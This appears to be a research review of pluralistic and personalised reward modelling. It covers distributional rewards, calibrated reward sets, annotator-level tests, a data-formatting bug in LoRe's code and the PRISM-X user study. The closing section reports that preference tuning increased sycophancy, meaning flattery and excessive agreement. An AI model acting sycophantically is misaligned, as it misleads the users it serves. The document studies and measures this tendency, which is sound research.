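Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with that response's percentile in the person's own ranking, then averages the percentiles. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. This hurts the low-income students, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

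Except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when the deviations come from random lapses of attention, but not when they arise because some people need information about a grant much more than others do.

In general, no algorithm can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add people with no preference until the original population is only 1% of the total, the average reward doesn't change, but at least 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Shirali and colleagues prove the result using this construction with ever larger multipliers.

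### Giving each response a spread

A developer can still learn which responses people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of rewards. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the model predicts

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((r − r′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible rewards, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

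They tested both on HH-RLHF without telling the model whether an annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. In the mean-and-spread version, the text explained 89% of the variation in rewards when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data is a sign that information was missing, but it doesn't show what that information was, and ordinary noise would also lower the figure.

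The spread of a response's score distribution can make a reward model more cautious. The cautious versions use the 1st percentile of that distribution as the response's score. The researchers tested how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

| Model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
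|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of rewards | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of rewards, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the spread of scores without penalising it made results worse. Penalising answers with a wide spread helped because harmful but useful answers score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. This penalty suits safety better than taste, since it would also mark down any answer that some people love and others dislike.

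Separate reward distributions for two responses don't show who prefers which. Suppose each response gets a reward of 1 from half the population and 0 from the other half. The people who like the first may all dislike the second, and vice versa, so everyone has a firm preference. Or half the people may like both and the other half neither, so nobody has a preference. The distributions are the same in both cases, and votes split 50/50 in both if people without a preference choose at random.

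The size of the spread is also ambiguous. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that the first response wins 92% of the time, and so do means of 20 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of judgements put the response above them, then

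s = (t₂ − t₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = t₁ + s · Φ⁻¹(q₁)

With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of judgements of a response are above 0 and 50% are above 1, the response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Shares of 60% and 40% imply a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.

The proof requires threshold labels that vary as people's opinions do. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues instead made the labels by taking one score per response from an existing reward model or a language model acting as judge, and applying two thresholds to it. These labels don't show how many people would find the response good, so the experiments don't show that the fitted spread measures human disagreement.

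The extra labels improved accuracy in some tests, possibly because they passed on the judge's knowledge. With MultiPref as training data and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2% with MultiPref but rose slightly with another training dataset, HelpSteer3.

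A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps of annotators even when its scale is right. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 28% of responses in HelpSteer2 had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, though some of these clusters will be due to chance because each response has only a few ratings. Their model turns random noise into a reward step by step, and repeated runs give a distribution that can take any shape. Several peaks in this distribution are only a weak sign of disagreement, since the model produced them for 63% of responses whose human ratings included both low and high scores, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

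### A set of reward functions that votes like the crowd

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a weighted set. Each function votes for the response it scores higher. If p̂ is the weighted share of functions that vote for y over y′, and p is the share of annotators who prefer y, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when

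average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

over random prompts and pairs of responses. On a pair with a 70/30 split, functions with 70% of the weight should favour one response and the rest the other.

They prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. One can see why by drawing k annotators at random and weighting their reward functions equally. The expected squared error on a pair is then p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for ε = 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. This shows that a small set exists, but a developer who doesn't have the annotators' reward functions still has to find one. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

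The researchers therefore build the set greedily, training each new reward model on the remaining errors of the earlier ones. In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward function that gives the same preference every time.

A set can win that comparison without learning anything. If a share m of annotators is in the majority on a pair, the best single function has an error of (1 − m)², while a set that always splits its vote evenly has an error of (m − 0.5)². The even split has a lower average error whenever m averages less than 75%. The average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so an even split would win on both. The average was 76% in PersonalLLM, whose labels come from models, and 84% in a set of human judgements of Reddit summaries. The Reddit result is therefore the best evidence that the method learns something about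 people's preferences.

A Bradley–Terry model can also match a split vote, but a language model tuned with it may choose the majority's response almost every time. A developer with a calibrated set of reward functions can instead tune one language model on each, then offer several answers, let users pick a model, or sample models in proportion to their weights.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that one can drop functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This guarantee is weak for contested data. With an average majority of 74%, even the best function disagrees with a random annotator 26% of the time. If ε = 0.01, then at any setting where the theorem guarantees anything, a function would count as an outlier only if it disagreed more than 100% of the time, which is impossible.

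The functions also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair would still split 50/50, but half the population would like B best. A perfectly calibrated set of functions could represent either population.

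### Steering from anonymised feedback

An anonymous crowd can also help a developer serve a new person who is willing to answer some questions. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this for simulated driving and robot tasks:

1. An encoder turns each recorded behaviour into a vector.
2. For every comparison in the crowd's data, they subtract the rejected behaviour's vector from the chosen one's.
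3. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since people may want more or less of the same thing.
4. A new user compares some behaviours, and directions that predict those answers well get more weight. The weighted sum is the user's reward.

This resembles LoRe, which combines shared rewards in different proportions for each person, but finding the directions requires no identities. Finding them also makes little use of the crowd's choices. Reversing a choice turns a difference d into −d, which leaves the product ddᵀ unchanged, and principal component analysis depends only on these products and the average difference. When people's preferences cancel out, that average is close to zero. The anonymised encoder doesn't use the choices at all. Most of the method's information about preferences must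 therefore come from the new user's own answers, while the crowd's data mainly show how behaviours can differ.

Kalra and colleagues also trained an encoder using information about which choices came from the same annotator. The table compares the two encoders in a simulated kitchen, where each user wants a robot arm to do one of two, three or four tasks, such as opening the microwave.

| | Accuracy on a new user's choices (2, 3, 4 tasks) | Success at the user's task (2, 3, 4 tasks) |
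|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 50%, 53%, 55% | 27%, 18%, 0% |
| Anonymised | 90%, 83%, 72% | 33%, 24%, 5% |
| With identities | 100%, 84%, 78% | 83%, 80%, 66% |

With three tasks, the two encoders predicted choices almost equally well, but the robot succeeded more than three times as often with the encoder that had used identities. Anonymity reduced performance much less in a simpler reaching task, where the average return was 28.6 without identities, 31.7 with them and 16.7 with one reward for everyone. Each simulated user cared about a single goal, and nobody has shown that the results apply to language models.

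### Two camps or one uncertain population?

Like the earlier 60/40 split, a 70/30 split may come from two camps or from people who are all unsure. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the second case with the Luce choice rule, another name for the Bradley–Terry model. Asking each person twice tells the two cases apart, provided they don't remember their first answer.

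| Population | y twice | One of each | y′ twice | Variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses y 70% of the time | 49% | 42% | 9% | 0 |
| 75% choose y nine times in ten, 25% one time in ten | 61% | 18% | 21% | 0.12 |
| 70% always choose y, 30% always y′ | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.21 |

The developer only needs pairs of labels linked to one person. If J₁ is the probability that a person chooses y twice, and J₂ the probability of choosing y first and y′ second, the variance of people's choice rates (a quarter of the earlier V) is

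J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

In the middle row, J₁ is 0.61 and J₂ is half of 0.18, or 0.09. They sum to 0.70, so the variance is 0.61 − 0.70² = 0.12. As with the repeat-question tests, this variance includes differences in how carefully annotators work as well as differences in their values.

The linked labels can be for different pairs. Shirali and colleagues train a network to predict how one person will answer two different comparisons, then use it to estimate J₁ and J₂ for a single pair. This relies on the network generalising well, but the data only need to show that the same person gave both labels. A developer could publish such links without names, profiles or a longer record of anyone's choices.

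### How much annotator information is enough?

Shirali and colleagues want one language model that maximises the average reward across types of user. Adding an arbitrary constant to all of one person's rewards leaves that person's choices unchanged. The researchers use the average because these constants don't affect how a weighted average ranks models, while a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off person" would depend on them. The weights are still a political choice, and the researchers note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

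Linked pairs of labels allow an approximate correction. If Δ is the average reward gap and Var is the variance of people's gaps, then

P(y preferred to y′) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · Var

Ordinary training uses only the first term. Suppose half the population chooses y 80% of the time and the other half 60%, so the true overall rate is 70%. The first term gives 71.0%, and the corrected formula gives 70.0%. For the middle row of the table, the first term gives 75% and the corrected formula gives 58%, so the correction overshoots when people disagree strongly. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained model towards the responses with the highest average reward.

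A method that converges on the right answer with unlimited data, which statisticians call consistent, needs far more information. Shirali and colleagues have one annotator of every type label each pair, then train only on the pairs where all of them agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a unanimous panel chose y is

σ(number of types × average reward gap)

so the unanimous pairs reveal the average. In the earlier example, a panel would have four people who gain 1 from A and one who gains 10 from B. Unanimous panels favour B by about 400 to 1, in line with average utility and against the majority. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous.

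Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, cannot use the other 189 as well and remain consistent. With more than three equally common types, any consistent loss of this kind has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree, which means discarding most of the data.

They tried the unanimous loss on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of a directly trained language model from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three users agreed, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of discarding pairs. With real annotators, discarding pairs could easily lower agreement by more than the four points gained.

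They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type of user, averaging the rewards and using the result to relabel the data. This method is consistent and uses every label, but the developer has to know each annotator's type.

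## Does knowing the annotator improve predictions on real data?

Knowing the annotator improves predictions only if a person's own past choices predict their next choice better than other people's choices do. A personal model can also beat a pooled one for unrelated reasons, such as a better loss function or a larger network. A clean test is therefore to remove only what a fitted model learned about individuals and check whether its predictions get worse.

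### Taking out the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test in their work on Reward Basis Decomposition (November 2026). Their model uses partial pooling, so annotator u's weights on the shared directions are a common part plus a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Training fits the shared part of the model and the personal terms δ_u together. Setting every δ_u to zero afterwards leaves an ordinary pooled reward model with the same features and training data. Any resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contributed.

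The main test used 200 Community Alignment annotators who worked in English and had at least 50 preference pairs each. The median annotator had 225 pairs, or about 75 choices if each choice among four responses gives three pairs. The features were fixed embeddings from Skywork-Reward, a published reward model. The researchers held out a fifth of the conversation turns for the final test.

Setting every δ_u to zero changed held-out accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019 (spread across runs). The full model predicted about 67% of choices correctly, 3 percentage points more than Skywork-Reward itself, and the whole improvement came from the shared direction.

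Eldagla and colleagues found no gain at any of the nine penalty strengths they tried, including zero, so the lack of gain was not just due to a strong penalty keeping the deviations too small. They also found no gain among the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. However, training stopped once the validation score levelled off, which may have limited the deviations even without a penalty.

They also tested the model on 60 people whose choices were not in its training data. They froze the shared parts and fitted only a new δ_u for each person, using some of that person's pairs.

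| Pairs from the new person | Shared direction only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adapting to the person never beat using the shared direction. The differences at 5 and 25 pairs were within the spread across runs, and those at 10 and 50 pairs were slightly larger.

Another check split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%. Changing the dataset made a much bigger difference. A direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, while one fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5% in the same comparison.

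### Could the method have found a difference?

A null result means little if the method can't detect personal differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 simulated people with different likes and dislikes along ten qualities. All 60 judged responses from the same pool, because if each person had judged responses written to suit them, a single shared direction could have succeeded by detecting whom a response was written for. On this data, a person's own direction predicted their choices better than another person's did, by 0.40 in accuracy on average. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was approximately zero.

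A second control used PRISM's real embeddings. The researchers picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and then gave two groups of annotators opposite preferences in that direction. Adding this signal raised accuracy from 0.54 to about 0.83, even though the method had only 15 pairs per person. So PRISM has enough data per person to reveal a difference of this kind.

However, the planted difference was very large. Even at the weakest strength tested, it was half as long as the typical distance between two responses' embeddings. The embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so two responses would normally differ by about 1/64 of that distance along a randomly chosen direction. The weakest planted difference was therefore about 32 times the normal size. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they could have missed weaker preferences, or preferences encoded differently.

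Both controls also defined people's preferences in terms of the embeddings. They therefore show that the method can find a preference the embeddings encode, but not that the embeddings encode what real people disagree about.

### A formatting error in LoRe's released code

When Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce LoRe's results, they got lower accuracies than Bose and colleagues had reported. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list. Rejected responses therefore reached the embedding model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen response from the formatting alone. The test pairs had the same flaw, so testing on new pairs didn't expose it.

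On PRISM, LoRe's accuracy was about 0.98 with the error and 0.59 without it, which is no better than the original reward model's. Eldagla and colleagues say they traced the discrepancy to this error through private correspondence with LoRe's authors. They also found that the code took a column from one of the network's internal layers instead of the weights that compute the reward, so the baseline was not the intended reward model.

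Accuracies from the faulty preparation are not evidence for personalisation, because the brackets identify the rejected response in the same way for every annotator, so a pooled model could use them too. The same applies to any later study that prepared its data with this code. A reader can check a study for the problem by comparing its LoRe baseline with the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues report 60.0% for LoRe on PRISM, which is close to that figure, so the error probably didn't affect their comparison.

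The correction removes some of the most impressive evidence for the idea behind LoRe, but doesn't refute it. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but correctly predicted only 61% of new ones, 3 points below Skywork-Reward. Most of what it learned about individuals was specific to the pairs it was trained on.

### Where personal models do better

Three 2026 studies report gains from using information about the person. Lee and colleagues combine shared rewards with an encoder of the person's past choices. P-GenRM, by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, generates criteria for each person. *Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, introduces a benchmark. The table compares these studies with Eldagla and colleagues' test on new annotators.

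| Study and data | Where the preferences come from | Did several people judge the same responses? | Pooled model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | People's own choices | On some prompts at most | 66.6% | 65.4–66.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | People's own choices | No | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | Own choices of selected people | No | 63.3% | 65.3% |
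| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated people | Possible, since the labels are simulated | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, 8B model | Constructed from written criteria | No, one question per person | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, 3B model | Constructed from written criteria | No, one question per person | 70.4% | 68.5% |

Lee and colleagues' largest gain was on PersonalLLM, where a setting controls how much the simulated people differ. The gain was 4.9 points at the most diverse setting and 1.9 at the least diverse, so the method does use differences between people when they exist. On PRISM, the gain was 1.7 points.

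Even that small gain may not come from knowing the person. The method also uses a loss that shrinks uncertain reward gaps, and the pooled model doesn't. When the researchers replaced this loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. They didn't test the full model with everyone's weights set to the population average, which would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of knowing the person.

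Zhang and colleagues used data from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Other researchers had filtered both datasets for people whose choices seemed suited to personalisation, so a gain there is weak evidence of how often an ordinary annotator would benefit. Unlike the pooled model, P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it gives a score. Three earlier personalised methods, including VPL, scored 5 to 7 points lower than the pooled model on the same PRISM data.

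Another P-GenRM result is stronger evidence that knowing the annotator helps. The model's accuracy on PRISM was 65.3% when it used the person's own history and 57.7% when it used only the histories of eight similar people. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 72.7% and 66.9%. Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison, between a person's own direction and somebody else's, but got the opposite result. However, a history also contains the person's earlier prompts, so it may help by revealing the subject or context of the conversation. Giving the model another person's history on the same subject would help separate the effect of context from that of taste.

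### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Ma and colleagues started from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one response that covered these points and one that avoided them. The first counts as the user's choice, although the user never saw either response. Five annotators divided up the responses and checked them against the users' lists.

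In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, and the best one picked the intended response 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. That figure therefore doesn't show a failure to use information about the user. The same language model scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when given the user's list.

Without knowing the user, the models still did much better than chance, partly because the two responses differed in general quality. Annotators scored the chosen responses between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that some points on the lists are things almost anyone would want, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work.

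Information about the user had mixed effects. General reward models became less accurate when past questions were added directly to the input, but converting the questions into predicted criteria beforehand restored accuracy and often improved it. Among models trained for the task, adding a written persona helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A Bradley–Terry model on the smaller base, without the persona, performed best in all three subject areas. According to an appendix, even the version without the persona received some context about the user, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the persona.

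The benchmark tests whether a model can infer an unstated need. It doesn't show that a person's past choices predict their later ones, or that two people would disagree about the same pair. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends that users ideally judge the responses personalised for them. In that study, even trained annotators agreed only moderately about personalised responses, and reward models trained on their ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human judgements.

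### Are demographic groups the right unit?

If individuals provide too little data, a developer could pool people by age, gender or education. This works only if members of a group have similar preferences. Assuming that a group's average describes its members is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer blunt answers. A large survey would detect the difference, but someone who knew a person's group could guess their preference correctly only 55% of the time.

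In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps predict their judgements of toxic comments, using data from 5,002 annotators. Their starting model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment with annotators shuffled between groups. The real groups gave no significant gain over the starting model or the shuffled groups. For men, for example, the F1 score was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with them and 67.6 with shuffled groups.

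Demographics may still be informative. The starting model had already learned from about 22 judgements per person, which may have made group information redundant. Group information should help most with someone new, for whom the model has no judgements.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 people rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. For people in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions a little, and adding an ID number for each person improved them much more. Once the model had the ID number, the traits added nothing substantial. For new people, the traits gave no meaningful gain over the text alone.

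The earlier gain from traits came mainly from annotators with unusual combinations of traits. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about the groups she belongs to.

The large gain from identity numbers came from ratings of single texts, which may explain why it differs from Eldagla and colleagues' null result. A rater who is strict about one text is probably strict about others, and a model can learn this from an identity number. Strictness cancels out when the same person compares two responses. Consistent with this, Raj's calibration improved predicted ratings on PRISM but not pair accuracy. The rating study doesn't separate strictness from disagreement about particular texts, so it can't show how much of its gain would carry over to preference pairs.

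Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predicted how PRISM raters used the scale. After correction for multiple tests, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant, with η² = 0.018, so gender explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Given Raj's estimate of that variation, the average offsets of two equal-sized groups would differ by about 3 points on the 100-point scale, while individual offsets have a standard deviation of nearly 11. This result is about scale use and does not show whether groups prefer different responses.

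Zhang and colleagues tested preferences more directly by having Llama 3.1 8B predict, without training it for the task, which of two PRISM responses a person would choose. It was right 52.0% of the time with no information about the person, 53.0% with demographic traits and 56.2% with past choices. Past choices helped more than demographics, but some of that gain may come from showing the untrained model what PRISM annotators in general tend to like.

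### Three explanations for a null result

Eldagla and colleagues' result could mean that the annotators had no stable differences in values relevant to these pairs, in which case their disagreement would be noise. The close match between the two halves of Community Alignment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because random halves contain about the same mix of people and would produce similar shared directions even if individuals within each half differed strongly. Comparing a person's own direction with another person's gives better evidence, but it depends on how well the model can estimate those directions.

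The data are also compatible with differences in taste between annotators. If Community Alignment annotators were as consistent as the ChatGPT users in the earlier repeat study, and equally consistent on every pair, a perfect model of each person would predict about 80% of choices. The shared direction predicts about 67%. Personal tastes could explain some of the 13-point gap, but so could qualities that everyone values and the embeddings don't capture.

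The lack of improvement could also be due to too little data per person. Two results count against this explanation. Predictions did not improve even for annotators with 250 pairs, and 15 pairs were enough to recover planted preferences. But the planted preferences affected every pair. Suppose that 20% of people dislike a quality that most people like, and that this quality decides 10% of pairs. Correcting the model's predictions for these people on those pairs would affect only 2% of all predictions. If their accuracy on those pairs rose from 27% to 73%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points. With 225 pairs per person, three fifths of them used for training, each person would provide about 13 relevant examples. Errors in estimating so many personal terms could easily cancel such a small gain, even though the difference matters to the people concerned.

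Finally, the features may not encode the differences between annotators. Skywork-Reward's embeddings come from a network trained to produce a single score for everyone, and that training does little to preserve qualities on which people are evenly divided. Adding more pairs or changing the penalty on δ_u can't restore information that the embeddings have lost. P-GenRM works from the text itself, so its better results with a person's own history weakly support this explanation, though context could also account for them.

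*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of features and the number of examples can affect how well a classifier identifies annotators. Four annotators judged the same pairs of sentences and explained their answers. A classifier given the embedding of one sentence pair with its label and explanation identified the annotator 41.9% of the time, where chance is 25%. Removing much of the sentence pair's content from the embedding raised this to 56.5%, and averaging 50 such embeddings from the same person raised it to 96.4%. However, explanations reveal an annotator's writing style and preference labels don't, so recognising people from their choices should be much harder.

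### What would decide between them?

When many people judge the same pairs, researchers can look for stable differences between annotators without using any features of the text. To predict one annotator's choice on a new pair, a researcher could find the people who agreed with that annotator most often on other pairs and take their majority vote on the new one. If this predicts better than the majority vote of everyone, some annotators share stable patterns of choice.

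Some annotators will look alike by chance, so the test needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues shuffled annotators' identities within each item, which preserves the item's labels and explanations but breaks their link to particular annotators. The same shuffle would work for preference pairs. Randomising the order of the responses would keep annotators who habitually click the first one from appearing to share a taste.

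| Explanation | Do like-minded people predict better than everyone? | What else should happen? |
|---|---|---|
| No stable differences | No, even with many pairs per person | A person's own history helps no more than another person's on the same subject |
| Too little data | Yes, once people share enough pairs | The gain from personal terms grows as each person labels more |
| Missing features | Yes | Personal terms help with new features on the same pairs, but not with more labels and the old features |

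Planting weaker preferences would also help by showing the smallest difference a method can detect with a given number of pairs. To test the features as well, researchers would have to plant the preference in the text. For example, they could simulate people who dislike bluntness and label the pairs by how blunt the words are, without using the embeddings.

If knowing the annotator improves predictions, the improvement would still partly reflect stable habits and different readings of the question, which only the earlier tests for rater error can separate from values. PRISM can't support the like-minded test because its annotators never rated the same items. Community Alignment has some prompts that several annotators judged, so it might support the test if the same people rated enough of those prompts in common.

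## Does the choice change how the trained language model behaves?

Developers fit reward models to change what a language model writes, and accuracy on held-out choices measures that change only indirectly. Giving the reward model the annotator's identity could make its predictions more accurate without improving the language model's answers. The answers could also improve with no visible gain in accuracy.

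### Why accuracy may not carry over

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, but tuning also depends on the size of the gap. With the earlier τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the better response by 1.6 and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by about 150, yet each counts as one correct prediction. Tuning also uses the rewards of responses the language model writes itself, which may be unlike any in the test pairs.

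A lack of improvement in the reward model's accuracy can also mislead, because the language model's behavior may still change. Bluntness may determine which answer is preferred in too few pairs to affect accuracy much. But every answer is blunt to some degree, so a language model that learned one person's dislike of bluntness could change all its answers to that person.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured how closely the two are linked. They used personal and pooled reward models to steer a language model while it wrote, without retraining it. At each step the language model proposes its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the method picks the token v with the highest value of

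log π(v) + λ · r(v)

Here π(v) is the language model's probability for v, r(v) is the reward for continuing with v, and λ sets the reward's influence. "Policy accuracy" is how often this combined score, summed over a whole response, is higher for the response the person chose.

Across methods, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR, a dataset of summaries where users differ in a simple matter of style, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only eight methods. On PRISM, the pooled reward model was more accurate than VPL (77.9% against 68.4%), but their policy accuracies were about the same. On TLDR, LoRe beat the pooled model on both measures, so a gain in reward model accuracy can carry over to the policy.

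Policy accuracy still only measures how well existing responses are ranked. To test new text, Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Steering a 3-billion-parameter language model with either a pooled reward model (85% accuracy) or a LoRe model (66%) gave a word-overlap score of 45.1 out of 100. The score without a reward model was 44.9, so steering hardly changed the titles, and the test was unlikely to show which reward model was better. Yet the pooled reward model scored the titles it had steered above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time. Adding similar examples of the researcher's past choices to the prompt raised the overlap to 46.8.

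This work covers small models and steering, not tuning, and the link may depend on the test pairs. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark tracks later performance, including performance after tuning, more closely than accuracy on existing benchmarks does.

### PRISM participants return

The most direct evidence comes from people judging models that had learned from their own earlier choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, about two years after they had first rated responses. Each compared four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which:

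- The base model was the version that Meta had released.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or also on a summary of their past choices and stated preferences.
- The pooled model was tuned on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The personal model was tuned on the same choices, with ten learned vectors for each participant placed before the prompt. As in LoRe, these were a personal mix of shared components.

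Neither tuned model used a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) rearranges the tuning formula so that the language model's own probabilities give the reward, τ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It then fits this reward with the Bradley–Terry loss. The choice between pooling annotators and conditioning on the annotator is the same as before.

Participants held four rounds of conversations, on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one prompt, picked the best of the replies from four models, and then talked to all four for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked and rated the models and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, from $0 to $10.

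| | Base | Prompted | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen after the first reply | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of being ranked first, relative to base | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to base | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly payment, relative to base | $0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

The personal model came first on every measure, but only narrowly. Of its four leads over the pooled model, only the 1.5-point lead in ratings remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooled tuning alone achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings and willingness to pay. Under the fitted choice model, participants shown first replies from only these two models would have picked the personal one 53% of the time.

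Descriptions of the user may still be useful despite the prompted model's poor result. That model's replies were the shortest, which explains much of the penalty, and Kirk and colleagues note that they used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. Ratings averaged 52 when the prompt described only the person's demographics, 59 when it also summarised their preferences, and 65 for the personal model.

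### How much of the gain comes from identity?

Even the small advantage over pooled tuning may not come from information about the person. The personal model had extra learned vectors and a different training loss, which also fitted a generic set of vectors for unknown users. A cleaner test would give participants the same model with the generic vectors or with somebody else's, but the experiment included neither version. The equivalent test for a reward model is to remove the per-annotator terms after fitting, which made no difference to held-out predictions on Community Alignment.

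The comparison could also understate the value of knowing a participant's identity. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if people returned with similar topics and style, the pooled model may already have adapted to them through their prompts, as in the example of the medical experts. The personal vectors also came from a few old choices, but participants' tastes had probably not changed much, since 92% agreed that their earlier description of ideal AI behaviour still represented their preferences.

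Participants' impressions are inconclusive. When asked which first reply felt most personalised, they chose the pooled model's more often than the prompted model's, although only the prompted model had information about them. The reply they found most personalised was also their favourite in 79% of cases, so they may partly have been reporting which reply they liked.

Length may explain part of the two tuned models' advantage. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the base model, and every additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, length alone would multiply the tuned models' odds by about 1.25. The actual multipliers were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personal one. After adjustment for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage over the base model in choices, rankings and ratings, while the pooled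 model's advantage shrank more. This is some evidence that the personal vectors captured more than a preference for long answers.

### What preference tuning amplified

Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the conversations for four traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Sycophancy means flattery and excessive agreement, and relationship-seeking means acting like a friend instead of a tool. The last column is the product of the two before it, a rough estimate of how much each trait contributes to ratings if the associations are causal.

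| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Implied change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | +1.1 |
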